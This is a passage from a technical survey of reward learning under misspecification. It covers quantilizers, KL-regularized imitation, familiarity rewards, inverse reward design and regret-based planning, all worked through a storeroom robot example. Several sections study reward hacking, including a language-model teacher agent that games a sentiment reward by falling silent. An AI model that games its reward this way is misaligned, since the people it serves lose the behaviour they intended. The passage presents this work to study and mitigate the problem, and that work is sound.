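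A *quantilizer* limits the policy by ranking the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and picking at random from the top fraction q, as summarized in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 paper while at MIRI.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If each action causes an unknown, non-negative amount of harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. This is the coverage bound with C = 1/q. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

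The imperfect clone from earlier tries the storeroom door 2% of the time, so its expected loss compared with always taking the corridor is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the storeroom route first, because r̂ predicts 9 for it and 7 for the corridor. The top tenth of the clone's behaviour therefore consists of all its storeroom trips (2% of its behaviour) and enough corridor trips to fill the remaining 8%. The quantilizer goes through the storeroom 20% of the time and loses 1.4 on average, exactly ten times the clone's loss. At q = 0.02, it always goes through the storeroom and loses 7.

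The bound depends on errors not cancelling out. If a demonstrator splits its time equally between two actions, one overvalued by 10 and the other undervalued by 10, the average error is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may choose only the overvalued action, making its average error 10. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is an upper limit on how far the reward can underestimate performance. If the reward can be wrong without limit in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

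Carey tested the method on three tasks whose given reward differed from the intended one: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers cloned only the demonstrations that scored highest under the given reward. They outperformed ordinary optimizers in all three tasks, but they improved substantially on cloning all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than cloning all the demonstrations in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

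According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, each one can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and these factors multiply. With q = 0.5 and 20 decisions, a particular sequence can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this with a method that chooses a whole policy at once and treats the unknown cost as a penalty term in the reward function. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

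### When the imitator cannot rule an action out

A KL penalty is only as reliable as its reference policy. The clone tries the storeroom door 2% of the time, although the demonstrator never does. A policy that matches the clone therefore has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training an imitator normally minimizes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator, rather than the imitator's divergence from the demonstrator. This penalizes the imitator for neglecting what the demonstrator does, but much less for adding things the demonstrator would not do.

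"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" argues that keeping a planner close to an imitator of the demonstrator works worst in unfamiliar situations, even if the imitator is ideal. The paper's ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts actions that maximize the reward. No demonstration can distinguish the two, because the event has never occurred. If describing the switch takes 10 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. The planner can then maximize the reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of no more than about 10 bits.

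That penalty does not grow with the length of the agent's life, and more demonstrations raise it only if they make the remaining new events harder to describe. In the storeroom example, the rule "take the corridor, but use the shortest route if another door opens" is easy to describe and fits every demonstration. An imitator that does not exclude behaviour consistent with the demonstrations has to give this rule some probability, and a planner can exploit that.

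Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The untrained model played the student and was also the reference for the KL limit. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for a 256-token conversation.

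With the larger KL budget, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the reward model scored as neutral, and these silent exchanges were so short that the agent could collect many neutral scores. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because once the conversation had gone quiet, the untrained model also predicted more silence. With the smaller budget of 10, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the trained one in 85% of comparisons for the smaller budget and 89% for the larger.

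The total budget matters more than the average per token. When the experimenters made the conversations longer without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small limit per step may therefore allow a complete change of behaviour over a long task.

The theory concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are usually simple, and silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. But the experiment did show a planner incurring a one-time penalty to reach a pattern that its imitator then continued.

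One possible response is to use a harsher penalty, such as chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Making a 2% action certain gives a KL divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of 49. If the untrained model had a 1 in 22,000 chance of going silent, making silence certain would give a KL divergence of 10 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, the chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher true reward than the KL penalty (16.94 versus 16.81, with the base model at 16.37), and its results varied less between runs. Total variation distance is a worse choice. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting it makes only actions that are optimal for the faulty reward more likely, even with a perfect imitator.

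Their own remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give the storeroom probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.3, and the corridor probabilities of 1, 0.98 and 0.7. The cautious imitator gives the storeroom 0 and the corridor 0.7, and asks for help 30% of the time. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the demonstrator.

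Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because they had no practical way to compute it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is good reason to think it covers all the important possibilities. Like the validators in selective imitation, the models help only if at least one of them flags a mistake.

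### Rewards that measure familiarity

A designer can also build the restriction into the reward, by training the agent to seek familiar states and actions instead of inferring what the demonstrator wanted. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to predict the first one's output on the demonstrated state-action pairs. Its predictions should be good for pairs like those and poor for others, so the method sets

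reward = exp(−σ × squared prediction error).

The reward is close to 1 on familiar pairs and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by σ. It stays fixed while the policy learns, which avoids the instability of adversarial training. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method works well with enough expert data but does worse when the data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that the method may struggle when the learner starts far from the expert's behaviour, where a reward near zero gives little guidance.

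Disagreement-regularized imitation (2020) uses several cloned policies to measure how familiar a state is. The policies tend to agree on demonstrated states and disagree elsewhere, so the method penalizes the learner for going where they disagree. Like any ensemble method, it misses errors that all the policies share.

### SR-Reward

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, build a familiarity reward from the *successor representation*, a summary of what usually follows a state and action. If φ(s, a) is a list of features, the successor representation M is the discounted total of those features that the demonstrator goes on to collect:

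M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × E[M(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the demonstrator's next state and action. A network learns M from the recorded steps, and the reward is the length of the vector M(s, a). The recordings need no rewards, and the network does not have to compete with a policy.

Azad and colleagues interpret the length as a measure of how often the demonstrator visited a pair, based on earlier work on counting visits, but leave a theoretical justification to future work. By definition, M describes what the demonstrator does after a pair, not how often it gets there. Suppose each cell in the storeroom example has its own feature, there is no discounting, and the network learns M exactly. The three corridor cells then get rewards of 2, 1.7 and 1.4, and the goal, the only cell worth reaching, gets 1. The reward falls along the way because fewer cells remain to be visited.

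The network also has to extrapolate to pairs outside the demonstrations. To keep it from giving them high rewards, Azad and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrated states and actions, and train the network to give each altered pair a reduced reward:

reward of the altered pair = exp(−distance / σ²) × reward of the original pair.

The distance is between the features of the original pair and those of the altered pair. The robot-hand tasks use σ = 0.3, so an altered pair at a distance of 0.1 should get 33% of the original reward, and one at 0.3 should get 4%. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, the network without this training gave noisy copies of the expert's trajectories almost the same reward as the originals. With the training, the reward fell steeply as the noise increased.

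The experiments used SR-Reward with two offline reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows results for one of them, SparseQL, on a scale where 100 is roughly the expert's level.

| Task | Cloning | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 87 | 82 |
| Walker2d | 71 | 84 | 74 |
| Open a door | 77 | 78 | 104 |
| Use a hammer | 114 | 71 | 117 |
| Move a ball | 93 | 81 | 91 |
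| Stack cubes | 51 | not available | 71 |
| Turn a tap | 20 | not available | 52 |

SR-Reward scored higher than cloning in nine of the paper's 11 tasks, though several differences were small. The advantage was largest for turning a tap and opening a door, followed by stacking cubes. In some of the robot-hand tasks, SR-Reward also did better than the true, hand-written reward, probably because that reward was difficult for the learning algorithm to optimize from fixed recordings. A familiarity reward gives such an algorithm a signal at every demonstrated step.

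The noisy samples all lie near the demonstrations, so the training doesn't constrain rewards further away. Azad and colleagues warn that inflated rewards there could mislead an agent that explores, and they recommend the method for offline learning. Their agents learned from recordings and worked in the same environment as the expert. A planner in a changed building faces the risk they warn about. If the storeroom looks quite unlike the corridor, no noisy sample resembles it, and the storeroom's reward could be anything.

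### How the planner becomes a copier

Even a perfect measure of familiarity can lead the robot to choose a worse route. Suppose it correctly gives the storeroom a reward of 0. With the corridor and goal rewards above, the corridor route scores 6.1 and the storeroom route 1, so the robot takes the corridor. That choice is right if the storeroom's true reward is −10, but it loses 2 units of reward if the true reward is −1. Better planning cannot recover that loss, because the reward reflects only that nobody demonstrated the shortcut and doesn't include the time penalty or the value of the goal.

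An inferred reward with a KL penalty keeps some of that information. For a single choice between routes, the best policy under the penalty picks each route with a probability proportional to

(clone's probability) × exp(predicted return / λ).

The clone again chooses the storeroom 2% of the time, and r̂ predicts 9 for that route and 7 for the corridor.

| Penalty weight λ | Chance of taking the storeroom | True return if the storeroom's reward is −10 | True return if it is −1 |
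|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure copying) | 2% | 6.86 | 7.04 |
| 2 | 5% | 6.63 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 13% | 6.08 | 7.26 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 3.31 | 8.05 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.11 | 8.97 |

The policy approaches the clone, including its 2% of mistakes, as λ grows, and the unrestricted planner as λ shrinks. Raising λ prevents the loss in the third column but also gives up the gain in the fourth. If the clone never chose the storeroom, the policy would give that choice zero probability for every λ above zero, and the robot could never use the shortcut.

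Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the inferred reward, but ρ is the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, and the demonstrations do not contain the true reward. They also construct tasks in which a policy that uses only familiar state-action pairs scores higher than the base policy under both rewards, yet the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. Staying close to the base policy loses little if that policy is already nearly optimal, but the demonstrator's old behaviour may no longer be nearly optimal in a changed environment.

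Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this trade-off by screening the experiences the agent learns from instead of tying the agent to a reference policy. When a new experience has a surprising reward, their method trains one copy of the agent with it and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

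It needs initial data in which the agent has not exploited any reward error, so that its estimate of return reflects the intended task. It also assumes this estimate is reasonably accurate for the policies it compares. The inferred reward in the storeroom example is wrong from the start, so an estimate based on it would favour the copy that goes through the storeroom.

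## Planning with a set of candidate rewards

Penalties and restrictions both start from a single inferred reward, although the demonstrations usually fit many others equally well. A planner can instead keep several candidate rewards and use all of them to choose a policy. In the storeroom example, suppose one candidate gives the storeroom −1, another gives it −10, and the two are identical for every other cell. The door was shut during the demonstrations, so they fit both candidates equally well.

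### Best-case, worst-case and average rules

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups according to how they handle the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrations:

- *Best-case* methods plan with any one reward from the set. They succeed if it happens to be the true one.
- *Worst-case* methods choose the policy whose largest regret, over all the rewards in the set, is as small as possible.
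- *Average* methods give each reward a weight and choose the policy with the lowest weighted average regret.

Write Regret(π; r) for the regret that π would have in the target environment if r were the true reward. The last two rules are then

worst case: minimize over π { max over r of Regret(π; r) },

average: minimize over π { Σ w(r) × Regret(π; r) },

where w(r) is the weight of reward r. In a Bayesian method, w(r) is the probability that r is the true reward.

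| Route | Return if storeroom is −1 | Return if it is −10 | Largest regret | Average return, equal odds | Average return, odds of 9 to 1 for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Storeroom | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | 8.1 |

A best-case planner's route depends on which candidate reward it picks. It goes through the storeroom if it picks −1 and takes the corridor if it picks −10. Most IRL methods and the transfer method of Hao and colleagues work this way.

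The worst-case rule chooses the corridor, because its largest regret is 2, compared with 7 for the storeroom. This choice doesn't depend on the odds, so it would be the same at 9 to 1. The average rule chooses the corridor at equal odds but switches to the storeroom once the probability of −1 passes 7/9, or about 78%, so it chooses the storeroom at 9 to 1. The demonstrations contain no information about this probability, so it must come from another source.

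The average rule, which minimizes average regret, is equivalent to ordinary planning with the average reward. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the candidates equals its return under the average reward. The best possible return under each candidate doesn't depend on the policy chosen, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing this average return. At odds of 9 to 1, the average reward for the storeroom is −1.9. The robot behaves as if it were certain of that value, and the disagreement between the candidates has no effect.

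A planner can account for disagreement among the candidate rewards by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of each route's return from its mean. At 9 to 1, the storeroom route has a standard deviation of 2.7, so subtracting a little over 0.4 standard deviations makes the robot choose the corridor again.

### Inverse reward design

The best-known method of this kind starts from a reward that a designer wrote, not one inferred from demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. A reward that works well in those situations may be wrong in others, much as an inferred reward may be. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, and not as a definition of what the designer wants everywhere. The method has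 five steps:

1. The designer writes weights w̃ for a list of features, aiming for good behaviour in the training environment.
2. The robot works out how it would behave there under w̃, and records φ̃, the average total of each feature along its trajectories.
3. For each candidate w for the true weights, the robot calculates the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃. This probability is exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w). Here w · φ̃ is the true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer might have written.
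4. The robot multiplies this probability by the prior probability of w and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate in light of the written reward.
5. The robot draws a sample of candidates from the posterior and plans for the worst of them.

Suppose a designer had written the storeroom example's reward, with −1 for the storeroom, for a building where the storeroom door was shut. The robot could not have entered the storeroom under any reward, so the storeroom's feature total is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and its weight has no effect on the calculation. If −1 and −10 were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely, even though the designer wrote −1.

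Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a sample of alternative rewards. The other uses the normalizing term from maximum-entropy IRL, which is equivalent to running IRL on β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces, as if the designer had supplied them. With this approximation, the method could also start from real demonstrations.

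### How to plan for the worst candidate

The robot can choose the candidate reward that gives the lowest value once for a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar cells. One candidate gives them −10 and −1, and another gives them −1 and −10. Under each candidate, the route totals −11, but taking the lowest value in each cell gives −20.

In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suggest this is because the robot has only a sample of candidates. The whole-route version needs a single sampled candidate that gives low rewards to lava and the other terrains to be avoided, while the step-by-step version can use a different candidate for each terrain.

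Planning for the lowest return also requires a reference point. In the storeroom example, the corridor returns 7 under both candidates and the storeroom route may return 0, so the corridor looks safer. If every return is instead measured relative to the storeroom route's return under the same candidate, the storeroom route scores 0 under both, while the corridor scores −2 if the storeroom's reward is −1 and 7 if it is −10. The corridor now has the lower worst score, so the robot goes through the storeroom, even though the ranking of the two routes under each candidate has not changed.

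Regret avoids this problem because it compares each policy with the best policy under the same candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues maximized the lowest return across the candidates and tried three reference points for measuring it. The first sets the start state's reward to zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it knows little about the alternatives. The second is the average reward the robot would have collected in the training environment, which makes a cautious planner fall back on its training behaviour, much as an imitator would. The third compares each route with the other routes available under the same candidate. The training reference worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

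*Variance* across the sampled candidates is another possible measure of risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), an extension of the method, describes a risk-averse policy as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little between the samples.

### The Lavaland tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a grid called Lavaland. The robot is meant to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the designer forgets that lava might exist. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experimenters counted how often the robot entered lava.

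In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for lava because one sensor registered it as the target. The risk-averse robot looked for a target that registered as the target on both sensors. It reliably avoided lava in both versions.

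The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The designer intended +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and turned these into a reward in one of two ways:

- **From the raw numbers:** A linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. The robot avoided lava almost as well as in the simple versions, because many weightings of those numbers fit the familiar terrains but disagree about lava.
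- **From a classifier:** A program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse. The program had no label for lava, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

These tests show that the method can avoid an unforeseen hazard in a small grid. The experimenters counted only entries into lava, so the tests do not measure what is lost when the method avoids unfamiliar terrain that is harmless or valuable.

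### A robot trained without mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. A person drove a wheeled robot through part of a simulated village, staying almost entirely on asphalt and avoiding the grass. That part of the village had no mud, but the test routes did.

The reward was a weighted sum of grass, mud and asphalt features. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. The method calculates the probability of each candidate given the demonstrations, then uses these to calculate the probability of each value for each weight. It measures the uncertainty of each weight by its entropy, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (every value equally likely). If a weight's entropy reaches a threshold, the method uses the lowest allowed value for that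 weight, and otherwise it uses the average. The robot therefore plans with only one reward, which saves computation while it drives.

Ellis and colleagues compared two priors with maximum-entropy IRL. The uniform prior excluded candidates with three equal weights and treated the rest as equally likely. The informed prior included an expected order of preference among the terrains. The table shows the share of the trajectory spent in mud, averaged over five runs, with the path length in brackets.

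| Test route | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% (336) | 6% (343) | 31% (327) |
| 2 | 0% (436) | 0% (431) | 17% (267) |
| 3 | 0% (455) | 0% (493) | 90% (465) |

Maximum-entropy IRL left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0, higher than the −0.30 it inferred for grass. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass, the same default-weight error as in the storeroom example. The Bayesian versions gave mud weights of −0.69 and −1.25, each below its weight for grass. On the second route, avoiding mud made the path over 60% longer.

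The explicitly risk-averse part of the method did not affect these results. The entropy for mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the method used the average weight in every case. The tests are therefore evidence for averaging over candidates, not for planning for the worst. No demonstration involved mud, so its average depended heavily on the allowed values, whose midpoint is −0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, mud and grass would both have had a weight of −2 under the uniform prior, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

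### Why the worst case needs a bound

The two storeroom candidates were −1 and −10, but because the door was shut, the demonstrations are consistent with any storeroom reward. Suppose this reward is x and the other rewards are known. The storeroom route then returns x + 10, which is x + 3 more than the corridor. The regret of taking the corridor grows without limit as x rises, and the regret of taking the storeroom grows without limit as x falls. Every policy, including one that chooses a route at random, therefore has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule ranks them all equally.

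Lazzati and Metelli construct a similar case and conclude that a worst-case method has to restrict the feasible set to a bounded region. An earlier method of theirs allows only rewards between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that it is unclear what bias this particular choice introduces. In the storeroom example, the bound can decide the route:

| Allowed storeroom rewards | Largest regret, corridor | Largest regret, storeroom | Choice |
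|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −1 | 2 | 7 | Corridor |
| −10 to 10 | 13 | 7 | Storeroom |
| −20 to 10 | 13 | 17 | Corridor |

Under this rule, a robot that must commit to one of the two routes takes the storeroom route whenever the midpoint of the allowed range is above −3. A range centred on zero therefore always favours the storeroom, however wide it is. The rule is cautious, but regret includes missed rewards, and missing a reward of +10 would mean a large regret. A planner that maximized the lowest return would take the corridor in all three rows, because the storeroom route could return 0 or less.

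The robot can reduce its largest expected regret further by choosing at random. With a range of −10 to −1, taking the storeroom 2/9 of the time makes the expected regret about 1.6 at either extreme, compared with 2 for always taking the corridor. This may be a reasonable hedge when losses are small and repeated, but less reasonable when the robot might break something irreplaceable.

A bound can also affect methods that pick a single reward. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. To avoid useless solutions such as a constant reward, they choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. If the demonstrators are optimal and nobody can reach the storeroom, any reward assigned to the storeroom could have increased that advantage elsewhere, so the method gives it 0, the lowest value allowed. This would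 discourage the robot from going in, but only because of how the method scales rewards.

### How a uniform prior favours some policies

The average rule needs a prior, and giving all rewards equal weight is impossible when the feasible set is unbounded. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the usual choice, dating from the first work on Bayesian IRL in 2007, is a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. This prior makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour before any demonstration is observed, even though it weights all rewards in that range equally.

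They prove this with a task with two states and two actions in each. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second. In the second state, both actions keep it there. The agent cares about the long run (γ is close to 1), so staying in the first state is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards available in the second. With three independent rewards from the same distribution, this happens one time in three. The uniform prior over rewards therefore favours leaving by two to one, because the second state offers two chances of a high reward, whereas a neutral prior over policies would make staying and leaving equally likely.

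Lazzati and Metelli propose a different set of allowed rewards. They limit the best return obtainable from each state and the *advantage* of each action, rather than the rewards themselves. The advantage is the return after taking that action minus the best return available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. With suitable limits, a uniform prior over this set gives every deterministic policy the same probability of being optimal. They prove similar results for the two models in which the demonstrator acts partly at random. However, the prior is neutral only in the source environment and may favour some policies in the target.

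### Reward centroids

Since the average rule amounts to planning with the average reward, the new prior would be easy to use if that average were easy to calculate. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *centroid* of the allowed part of the feasible set, and they derive an exact formula. For an optimal, deterministic demonstrator, the centroid (after rescaling) is:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state,
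- 0 for any other action in a visited state,
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions.

The formula is simple because each state's best return has the same limit above and below zero, so these returns average to zero and only the advantages remain. In a visited state, the demonstrated action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages on average. In an unvisited state, each action is equally likely to be the best. For an entropy-regularized demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid is log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

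Computing the centroid requires no model of the dynamics and little data. Suppose a deterministic demonstrator visits 100 states, each of which appears in at least 10% of demonstrations. Then about 76 sufficiently long demonstrations determine the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

In the storeroom example, suppose the robot has two actions in every cell and stays at the goal once it arrives. The corridor route earns 1 at every step. The storeroom route earns 0 for going through the door, 1/2 for crossing the storeroom and 1 per step after that. The robot therefore takes the corridor. This is the right choice if the storeroom's true reward is −10, but it loses 2 units of reward if the true reward is −1.

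In the blocked corridor, moving forward from the second cell is still the demonstrated action, so the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it pushes against the barrier. No other plan earns more, so it keeps pushing. Like the copier, it ends with a true return of −20, even though its planning accounts for the barrier.

Simulations by Lazzati and Metelli show the same tendency to copy. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps on a ten-by-ten grid and then stopped. In the target environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. Planning with the centroid produced a policy that repeated the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated cells as far as possible. This policy was similar to the one whose occupancy in the new grid was closest to the demonstrator's in the old one. The simulations had a specified demonstrator policy but no true reward, so they illustrate how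 the method behaves but don't measure its regret.

Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu and colleagues had already considered log π_E as a reward and found that it could cause errors in new environments. The new result shows that rewards of this form minimize average regret under a particular prior. How good a choice they are depends on how well that prior suits the task.

### Rob-ReL

Before choosing a plan, a designer may want to know how much the evidence leaves uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this by the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee, which they call the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the decision being made. The same demonstrations can be more informative for some decisions than for others.

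Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, calculates this quantity for one kind of question, which is how much better one given policy is than another. Among all the feasible rewards, it finds the largest difference between the two policies' returns, M, and the smallest, m. Its estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the greatest possible error is (M − m)/2. In the storeroom example, with a range of −10 to −1, the storeroom route could be from 7 worse than the corridor to 2 better. The estimate is −2.5, with a possible error of 4.5 either way, so the evidence does not show which route is better.

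The evidence can include imperfect demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories or policies, and it can come from environments whose dynamics differ from the target's. An engineer could therefore use Rob-ReL to compare a planned policy with a copied one in a simulator of the target environment, but it would not find a better policy than those two.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate it with a simulated road on which a driver, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles. Her true rewards for them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, so she prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. The algorithm had to estimate this preference from one demonstration and five comparisons. Across the feasible rewards, meaning those consistent with this evidence, the preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm estimated 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Using an arbitrary feasible reward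 could have produced an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the evidence did not determine which policy Alice preferred, even though only three rewards were unknown.

### Excessive caution

A planner that maximises its lowest return across the candidates avoids anything that even one candidate gives a low reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Even a very unlikely candidate can change the plan. Suppose the corridor is blocked, the robot can stand still for a return of 0, and the storeroom's reward is either −1 or −12. The storeroom route returns 9 or −2, so the robot stands still, even if −1 is 99 times as likely as −12.

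The worst-case regret rule does better here because it picks the storeroom route, which has a regret of at most 2, over standing still, which could have a regret of 9. The average rule also picks the storeroom route. Neither rule is safer in general. The worst-case regret rule picks the storeroom when the allowed range includes high rewards, and the average rule picks it when the prior gives a high probability to harmless ones.

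### Computational cost

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Finding one feasible reward means solving a linear program, which standard software can do efficiently. For the grid of 400 cells and five actions in Kim and colleagues' tests, the program has 2,400 unknowns, one for each state-action pair and one for each state. The average rule requires solving only one planning problem once the average reward is known, and the centroid formula gives that average directly.

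Worst-case regret is harder to compute because, for a fixed policy, regret is convex in the reward. Its largest value therefore lies at a corner of the feasible set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Rob-ReL avoids this difficulty because the difference between two fixed policies' returns is linear in the reward.

Bayesian methods have to cover the space of candidate rewards. The 64 candidates in the mud study were manageable, but ten terrains instead of three would give about a million, with the same four values per weight. The method in "Inverse Reward Design" also has to solve planning problems while it calculates the posterior. The paper describes this as a bottleneck and tests the method only on small grids.

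### Hazards that no candidate represents

All three rules can protect the robot only from hazards that at least one candidate penalizes. Suppose that under every candidate, a cell's reward depends only on its type of floor, and the storeroom has the same floor as the corridor. Every candidate that fits the corridor's −1 then also gives the storeroom −1, so even the most cautious rule sends the robot through. Ellis and colleagues say their method needs a feature for the unfamiliar terrain. Their robot had a "mud" feature from the start, even though no demonstration included mud.

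Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrains by their red, green and blue colour values. The true reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of those three numbers, so no candidate would come close to it. Their classifier tests had a related problem, because the candidates depended only on the labels for familiar terrains, and a lava cell labelled as the target looked safe under all of them.

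A wrong model of the demonstrator can also exclude the true reward from the set. Kim and colleagues guarantee good results only if their method does not overstate how close each demonstrator is to optimal. When that closeness is unknown, they suggest treating it as a setting to tune. Allowing for larger mistakes makes the method less likely to exclude the true reward, but it leaves more candidates to guard against. Adding features also leaves more candidates, so a designer who includes a feature for every conceivable hazard gives a cautious planner a reason to avoid almost everything new.

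## Collecting evidence where the reward is undetermined

Penalties, restrictions and sets of candidate rewards can limit the damage from a wrong reward, but they do not correct the reward. A designer needs new evidence to find out how bad the storeroom is. They can record the demonstrator in another environment, or ask a person about situations that nobody has demonstrated.

### Demonstrations under two dynamics

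While the ramp was dry, the parcel robot's demonstrations fit the true reward and the shaped one equally well. The shaped reward gave the rewards for delivery earlier, at the junction. Suppose an entropy-regularized demonstrator also works when the ramp is wet. The dry ramp returns 1 more than the lift, so the demonstrator takes the ramp 2.7 times as often as the lift. The wet ramp returns 1 less than the lift, so the demonstrator takes the lift 2.7 times as often as the ramp. Under the shaped reward, it would still favour the ramp by 2.7 to 1 in the wet, so about ten wet runs would usually be enough to rule that reward out.

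The two environments also determine part of the reward exactly. Write d for the reward for driving up the ramp, h for handing over on the platform, f for leaving the parcel at the foot of the ramp, and L for the lift route's whole return. The two preferences then give

dry: d + h − L = 1,

wet: d + (h + f)/2 − L = −1.

Subtracting the second from the first gives h − f = 4, so handing over on the platform must be worth 4 more than leaving the parcel at the foot. The shaped reward gives both zero. Because the lift works the same way in both environments, the demonstrations still do not determine how its return of 3 is divided between the ride and the handover.

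Earlier work found a general condition for two environments to settle everything except a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

P⁰ and P¹ are the two environments' transition matrices, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each of the |S| states. E has the same shape, with a 1 where the row's state matches the column's and 0 elsewhere. Each column of E − γP is the negative of the change that potential shaping makes to the reward when that column's state has a potential of 1 and the others 0.

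The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It can't reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping under any dynamics, so the spans of the two sets of columns both contain these constant shifts. If the condition holds, the spans have nothing else in common, and the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

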